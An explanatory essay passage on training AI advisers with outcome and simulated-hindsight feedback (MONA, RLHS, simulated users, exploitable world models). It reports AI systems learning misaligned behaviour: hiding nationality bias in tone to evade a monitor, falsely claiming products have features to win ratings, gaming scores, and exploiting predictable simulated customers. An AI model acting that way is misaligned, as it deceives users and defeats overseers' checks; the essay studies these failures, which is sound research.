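In the loan setting, ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through its tone. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher favourably and raised doubts about an English teacher with the same income and expenses. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality rarely flagged these descriptions. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality. In the programming setting, MONA produced lower scores in training but better programs.

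The cheating came back when the overseer's forecast depended on results. The researchers had a separate, fixed model make the loan decision from each summary and scored the summary by the outcome. The model in training again learned to reveal nationality through the tone of its summaries.

The researchers designed these settings to reward cheating, and the two with language models had only two steps, so they don't show how often the problem would arise in practice. MONA also prevents a model from learning a brilliant strategy if its overseer doesn't see why it would work. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, and they say it can't fix sycophancy, which needs only one step.

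That last limit matters most for the home-office deduction. MONA would reward the wrong answer just as ordinary approval training does, whereas an auditor's decision would correct it. Outcome feedback seems the better choice for a chatbot that answers one question, since it has little opportunity to interfere with an audit two years later. The case for MONA is stronger when an agent keeps the taxpayer's accounts, because it has many such opportunities.

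### Results that are hard to fake

With some outcomes, a model has almost no way to cheat. An AI agent that forecasts the temperature in Dallas can't change the weather or the official record of it. In the study with Metaculus questions, Turtel and colleagues used a separate AI to decide from later news whether each event in the training data had happened. The separate AI never saw the forecasts, so the model in training couldn't raise its score by writing more persuasively.

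Cursor makes a similar case for feedback from real users, who are trying to get work done and are less forgiving than a simulated test. Jackson and colleagues write that each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report". That is a reasonable hope for code, which often fails visibly. But Composer's habit of asking questions instead of making edits raised its score until Cursor's staff noticed the habit while monitoring and changed the scoring rule.

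Advice differs from forecasting because it is supposed to change what happens. A developer therefore can't train an advice model on results the model has no influence over, but it can use results that somebody else records. A chatbot can make a café owner feel successful without adding any money to her bank account. If the same AI also does her bookkeeping, the developer should use the bank's records instead of the books the AI keeps.

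Official decisions are hard to fake too, but they may cover only a few cases. Suppose the tax authority audits 5% of the people who claim a home office. If the developer counts every unaudited return as a success, the wrong advice will be marked successful at least 95% of the time. If the developer leaves those returns out, it can train only on the few that auditors chose, perhaps because they already looked suspicious.

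## Can simulated consequences stand in for real ones?

Auditors check so few tax returns that a developer might prefer to have an AI predict what they would decide. A prediction takes seconds, and the developer can make one for every taxpayer in the training data. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After a chatbot gives advice, another AI simulates what happens to the person who follows it. The rater sees the result before rating the advice, so training uses hindsight feedback about events that never happened. The final version was published in July 2026 in the findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting.

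### Foresight value and hindsight value

When a customer finishes asking a shop's chatbot about televisions, she can rate only what she expects to happen. Liang and colleagues call this expectation the *foresight value*:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as which televisions have 8K resolution, and $z$ is her state of mind after the chat. $EU(s, z)$ is her expected utility, meaning how well things will turn out for her on average if the facts are $s$ and she acts as someone in state of mind $z$ would. The formula averages this over $b$, her own beliefs about the facts. The *hindsight value* averages it over probabilities $w$ from a *world model*, an AI that predicts events:

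$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the customer more optimistic, but it can't raise the hindsight value that way if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input. The customer's state of mind still affects both values, because it determines what she buys.

Suppose none of the shop's televisions has 8K, and a television would be worth 1 point to her with 8K and −1 point without it. If the chatbot tells her the truth, she buys nothing and gets 0. If it falsely says that the cheapest one has 8K, and she is 95% sure that it does, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If a world model puts the chance of 8K at 10%, the hindsight value of the same purchase is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. The false answer would therefore be rated higher than the honest one immediately, but lower after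 a simulated delivery.

The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees $N$ steps ahead, the measured difference in utility between two chatbots is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst results possible in one step, and $\gamma$ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. Suppose the steps are months and $r_{\max} - r_{\min}$ is 1 point. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the possible error is 9 points with no look ahead and 0.7 points with two years of it. If the user cares almost as much about later months ($\gamma = 0.99$), two years of hindsight still leaves a possible error of 78 points, compared with 99 at the start. These are worst cases, and they concern only events after the simulation stops. The proof sets no limit on the harm from a simulation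 that gets events wrong.

### How the training works

The main experiments take place in an online shop much like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, a study that Liang and Hu also led. One round of training data comes about as follows:

1. A simulated customer who needs a certain feature asks the chatbot about three products.
2. The customer buys one of them or leaves without buying.
3. The world model reports whether the purchase has the feature.
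4. The customer compares the whole experience with a visit to a second shop and picks the better one.
5. Training shifts the chatbot towards the kind of answer that customers preferred.

The RLHF version leaves out the third step. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, served as both the customer and the world model, so no person took part in the training. The customer learns only about the product she bought under *partial hindsight*, but has all the relevant information under full hindsight, which Liang and colleagues call oracle hindsight.

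The researchers used a separate score, which they call true utility, to measure how well customers had actually done. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys an unsuitable product scores −1. A customer who buys a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid.

In one example, a customer wants an 8K television. Options A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) have 8K, but the listing for option B ($1,010) doesn't give the resolution. Buying C scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K and was the cheapest choice, so the customer bought it. That purchase scores −1 if B turns out not to have 8K. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended C.

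The rule is crude. An unsuitable $500 television scores as low as an unsuitable $5,000 one, and any suitable television, however overpriced, scores higher than buying nothing. But the rule separates what the customer got from how she felt about the chat.

### Results with simulated customers

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models. For each task, Liang and colleagues trained them on 10,000 comparisons and tested them on 1,200 new cases. They used two training methods. PPO trains a reward model and scores new answers as the chatbot produces them, while DPO learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons. The results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1, were:

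| Method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A satisfaction score of 0.97 is about 4.9 on a five-point scale. Yet at least 71% of those customers must have bought something unsuitable, because the lowest possible score is −1 and customers who bought nothing unsuitable score 0 or more. The chatbot that produced new answers during training did more harm than the one that learned from a fixed set, presumably because it had more chances to learn what pleased customers.

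Partial hindsight made average utility positive but modest. The pattern was the same when Llama-3-8B recommended restaurants and online courses. Immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered utility, and hindsight raised utility.

The researchers also gave standard truthfulness tests to models they had trained only in the shop. On one set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS. On another test, in which a model has to recognise made-up answers to questions, the scores were 0.57, 0.50 and 0.58, so hindsight training mostly avoided the damage that RLHF did. Honesty about televisions therefore carried over a little to other subjects, but sycophancy barely changed. The models' answers shifted with the user's stated preferences 68.5% of the time before training, 70.0% after RLHF and 66.7% after RLHS.

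### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two DPO-trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Each participant saw three products with hidden features and had to find one that met a requirement. They could ask the chatbot about the feature and the price, and it answered with replies the researchers had generated beforehand. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

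| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings differed by 0.05, which is well within chance. A developer that compared them on satisfaction at the end of the chat would have no reason to prefer the one that served customers better. The outcome changed people's ratings of the RLHF chatbot by more than a full point.

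The researchers told every buyer the outcome, so $q$, the chance of noticing an error, was 1. This affects the second ratings and the regret rate but not true utility, because participants chose their products before they learned the outcome. RLHS would therefore have left them better off even if nobody had discovered a mistake. That is the best argument for the method, because it means the simulation can make errors visible during training, so users don't have to find them later.

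Guaranteed discovery matters much more for ordinary hindsight feedback from real users. Suppose a share $q$ of customers learn the outcome and the rest keep their first opinion. Using the study's averages, the later rating is $3.74 - 1.09q$ for the RLHF chatbot and $3.69 + 0.02q$ for the RLHS one. If nobody finds out, as with the cold remedy, the RLHS chatbot has no lead even though it is better. It moves ahead once $q$ passes about 4.5%, but if 10% find out, it is ahead by only 0.06 points, and a developer would need well over 4,000 ratings of each chatbot to detect the difference reliably.

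The study has other limits. Participants spent about five minutes on it and worked from a requirement the researchers had given them rather than one of their own. No group used the original model, without either kind of training, so the results show that RLHS beats RLHF but not how much it improves on that model. The models were also small, and a more capable one might find subtler ways to please users.

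The facts were also unusually simple. The chatbot had a table listing each product's price and eight features. It could check at a glance whether a television had 8K, but nobody has a table showing whether a café will succeed.

Even in the simulated shop, partial hindsight could leave an error hidden. In one case that Liang and colleagues report as a failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only A met the requirement, so the customer bought it. A simulated delivery would have confirmed that the racks were adjustable. She scored 0.81 and would have been satisfied, because she would not have learned that she could have saved $180. Full hindsight would reveal the cheaper machine, but outside the laboratory buyers seldom learn about all the options they didn't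 choose.

### Whether errors in the simulator do harm

Liang and colleagues argue that because a world model's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, "the AI has no incentive to distort them". This is right as far as persuasion goes, since the prediction about a given television stays the same however persuasive the chatbot is. But the chatbot still influences which television the customer buys, and therefore which prediction the rater sees.

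How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. If the simulator misreports one purchase in five at random, recommending an unsuitable television earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and recommending a suitable one at the best price earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The feedback is noisier, but it still favours honest advice. But if the simulator always reports that a certain brand has 8K when it doesn't, falsely recommending that brand earns 1 point every time. Training then teaches the chatbot to do it, even if the chatbot has no plan to fool the simulator.

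Such an error is easier to find when the system can choose from more advice. If each of three unsuitable products has an independent 10% chance of a fixed error in its favour, there is a 27% chance that at least one looks suitable. With 30 products, the chance is 96%.

Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by using Llama-2-7B as its own world model. With PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the much larger Llama-3.1-70B was the simulator and −0.71 with immediate feedback. This is good evidence that the method can tolerate an inaccurate simulator. However, the researchers drew each product's features at random, so a mistake about one product was unlikely to recur in a way that training could reward. Real brands, tax rules and remedies keep their properties from one conversation to the next, so a simulator's mistakes about them would recur.

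A mathematical result suggests that fixed errors are hard to make harmless. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulator as exploitable if there are two ways of behaving, $A$ and $B$, such that

$$J_{\text{real}}(A) > J_{\text{real}}(B) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{sim}}(B) > J_{\text{sim}}(A)$$

where $J$ is the average total reward. In other words, $A$ is better in reality and $B$ is better in the simulation. The paper proves that if an AI can vary its behaviour smoothly, every imperfect simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all behaviours exactly as reality does or gives them all the same value. Keeping the simulator fixed and out of the AI's reach doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes both.

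The theorem shows that such a pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the loss will be large. Both behaviours might be terrible and ones no developer would consider. The paper also derives a *safe horizon*, a limit on how far ahead an AI can plan in the simulation without encountering a reversal too large to ignore. This limit is in tension with the proof in *RLHS*, where looking further ahead makes hindsight more accurate. A simulation long enough to include the audit may be too unreliable to trust. For example, if each simulated month has a 5% chance of containing an important mistake, a two-year simulation has only a 29% chance of containing none.

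*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports an extreme example from robotics. Researchers built simulators from 10,000 rows of recorded walking that included no falls. The simulators predicted other recordings accurately, but they were less reliable for training controllers. In some simulators, the trained controllers fell in at most one of 512 simulated episodes, yet the same controllers fell in all 80 trials outside the learned simulator. Training had led the robot into movements that the recordings didn't cover, where the simulator wrongly predicted that it would stay upright. A simulator of chatbot users might have a similar gap if it is trained on conversations, since nearly all conversations end before the user learns of an error from something like an auditor's letter.

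Even a simulator that is accurate on every training case could cause trouble later. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that if an evaluator makes mistakes in any situation outside the training data, there is always a risk that the model has learned to match the evaluator instead of the truth. A model that matches the evaluator and one that matches the truth would give the same answers until the first case in which the evaluator is wrong.

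Training in a simulation sometimes works better than training with the real system, though. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language models as simulators, describes a project in which a single model simulated office software and scored an agent's work. On one benchmark, agents trained this way beat agents trained with the real software, perhaps because the simulated responses were more consistent. The survey also describes a recurring problem called *hallucination drift*, in which the simulator's responses move further from what any real system would do as an agent explores situations that the simulator's training didn't cover.

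One remedy is to look for the simulator's errors before the chatbot finds them. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes training a simulator against an opponent that searches for the behaviour whose simulated value differs most from its real value. This could catch the television brand that the simulator always gets wrong. But a developer needs some real results to measure the difference, so simulation reduces the need to wait for them but doesn't remove it.

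### Simulated people

The customer in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop is also simulated. She has to see the chatbot's answer to act on it, so she can be a weak point even when the world model is perfect.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) shows how this can happen. An agent handled customer service requests and was scored only on whether it left the company's database in the right state, so flattering the customer earned nothing directly. In training, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, using either predictable or varied wording. The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher training scores. Its performance on retail tasks stayed high throughout training with that customer, but when GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, performance rose for 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply.

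The researchers think the agent had learned phrases that drew extra hints from the predictable customer, though they can't prove this from the scores alone. The agent trained with varied wording held up better and eventually overtook the first. The researchers suggest varying the customers further by using several models and having them interrupt or make mistakes.

Simulated users also tend to be too easy to please. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 AI simulators played customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The agent serving them succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. As a simulated customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Simulators also gave more information at the start and were less accusing when things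 went wrong.

Their ratings were also too generous. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did for being human-like and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and instructions meant to make one model behave more like a person made it less realistic overall. If a developer used such a model to play the taxpayer, the model might ask a polite follow-up question when a real person would be furious.

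Liang and colleagues did check their simulated customer against people. In ten scenarios, each judged by 30 participants, Llama-3.1-70B always preferred the same shop as the majority, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and a simulator that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching all ten. The task was also easier than the ones Zhou and colleagues used, because most people react similarly to a shop that sells them the wrong television.

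More realistic simulated users make better assistants. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained two versions of a small assistant, each with a different kind of simulated user, and tested them with 283 people. The version trained with a language model instructed to act like a user won 51% of comparisons against the original assistant, which is no detectable improvement. The version trained with a simulator that had learned from real chatbot users' messages won 58%.

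A larger simulator helped only if it had learned from real users. The gains were greatest in open-ended work such as creative writing. On a separate set of tasks from real users, the better assistant was clearer and more specific, but its numbers and code were no more accurate. Participants judged which assistant they preferred, not how its advice turned out, so the study shows that realistic simulated users improve approval training but not that they make up for missing consequences.

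To make simulated users more realistic, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a simulator when an AI judge can't tell its messages from a real user's. A taxpayer simulated this way should be more believable, and may therefore be as slow to notice a mistake as a real one.

A simulated user's role in scoring matters as much as its realism. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), one version of the training rewards an assistant for the simulated user's own satisfaction at each turn, so it is still approval training, with a simulated user in place of a real one. In *MIMESIS* (2026), the simulator learns from human conversations and supplies the user's messages, but a separate score measures whether the agent did the task. The developers hold the simulator fixed while they train the agent, so any exploitable habits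 the simulator has will stay the same throughout.

### When the simulator has to read the answer

A developer can easily keep the conversation out of the world model's input in a shop, because the outcome depends only on which product the customer buys. With much other advice, the outcome depends on the words themselves. If a chatbot drafts a letter to a landlord, nobody can predict the landlord's reply without reading the letter. The developer then has to include the letter in the input, and the world model might overrate a persuasive but bad letter, as a user might.

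In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept this risk to simulate consequences for society as a whole. Their system gives a language model a user's question and the chatbot's answer, and prompts it to predict possible consequences, then the consequences of those. The system rates each event for likelihood, timing and severity, and describes how it would affect groups such as small business owners. The chatbot uses these descriptions to rewrite its answer, and the researchers can then train it to prefer the rewritten version.

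In one test, an engineer asked how to write software that would detect an emissions test and temporarily change the engine's performance. The chatbot first explained how to do it, then advised against the plan after the simulation predicted an official investigation and a public outcry. Sun and colleagues based the question on the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They left out names and dates, but a model trained on years of news could easily have learned what happened to Volkswagen, which makes this a less convincing test of whether the system can foresee something new.

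GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the system's answers to those of the strongest alternative method in over 70% of comparisons on average. The answers therefore looked safer to another AI, but this doesn't show that the predicted events would have happened. Of the errors the researchers found in the simulated events, 71.6% were errors of cause and effect. This figure doesn't measure how common errors were, but the type of error matters because a simulation of consequences has to get cause and effect right.

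### Use by AI companies

Companies have taken up parts of this approach. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues), a project of the University of Illinois and Salesforce's AI research group, trains agents through long exchanges with simulated users. The closest published work from a leading chatbot developer is OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model trained on invented but realistic conversations, each putting a trait such as honesty or openness to correction under pressure. These conversations made up a small part of the training data. On 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and sycophancy, the model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training.

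A model trained on these traits only in health conversations also behaved better in other fields. This resembles the transfer from shopping to truthfulness in *RLHS*, but in a much more capable model. However, Jagadeesh and colleagues describe rewarding the model for how it behaves, not for what later happens to a simulated user. Their approach avoids having to predict the future, and it should help whenever a grader can recognise dishonesty in the answer itself. A grader that has the tax rule wrong could still reward a chatbot for admitting uncertainty, but not for getting the deduction right.

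### Which advice a simulator could judge

The crashing script needs no simulated future, because a computer can run it.

For the home-office deduction, simulating an auditor means applying the tax rule. A simulator with the official rules and the taxpayer's circumstances could correctly report that an auditor would disallow the claim. If the developer instead simulates the auditor with a copy of the chatbot that misunderstands the rule in the same way, the simulated auditor will allow the claim. The quality of the feedback therefore depends on the rules the developer supplies, and the simulation mainly helps by showing the rater what the mistake would cost.

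Too much realism would make the feedback worse. Suppose an unlawful deduction saves the taxpayer $500, and the tax authority audits 5% of such claims, takes back the $500 and adds a $100 penalty. Claiming the deduction is then worth 0.95 × $500 − 0.05 × $100 = $470 on average, so a faithful simulation of her finances would reward the wrong answer. To correct this, the developer would have to simulate an audit every time, or count an unlawful claim as a failure whether or not anyone catches it.

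Unlike ordinary experience, a simulator can show a rater the same man with the same cold twice, once with the remedy and once without. If he recovers on the same day in both versions, the rater has no reason to credit the remedy. But the comparison works only if the simulator correctly predicts that the remedy does nothing. A language model trained on thousands of enthusiastic customer reviews might simulate a faster recovery with the remedy.

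The café is the hardest case. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a test of how accurately language models predict the effects of an agent's actions, gives the model the current situation and the exact logic of each action. Its results may not carry over to a new business, where nearly all the rules are implicit. A simulator could describe a plausible first year for the café, with rent, regular customers and a rival across the street. But if it had learned mainly from stories of successful cafés, it would be too optimistic about all of them. Training would then favour a chatbot that encourages people to open cafés, and the developer would discover the error only after real cafés had closed.
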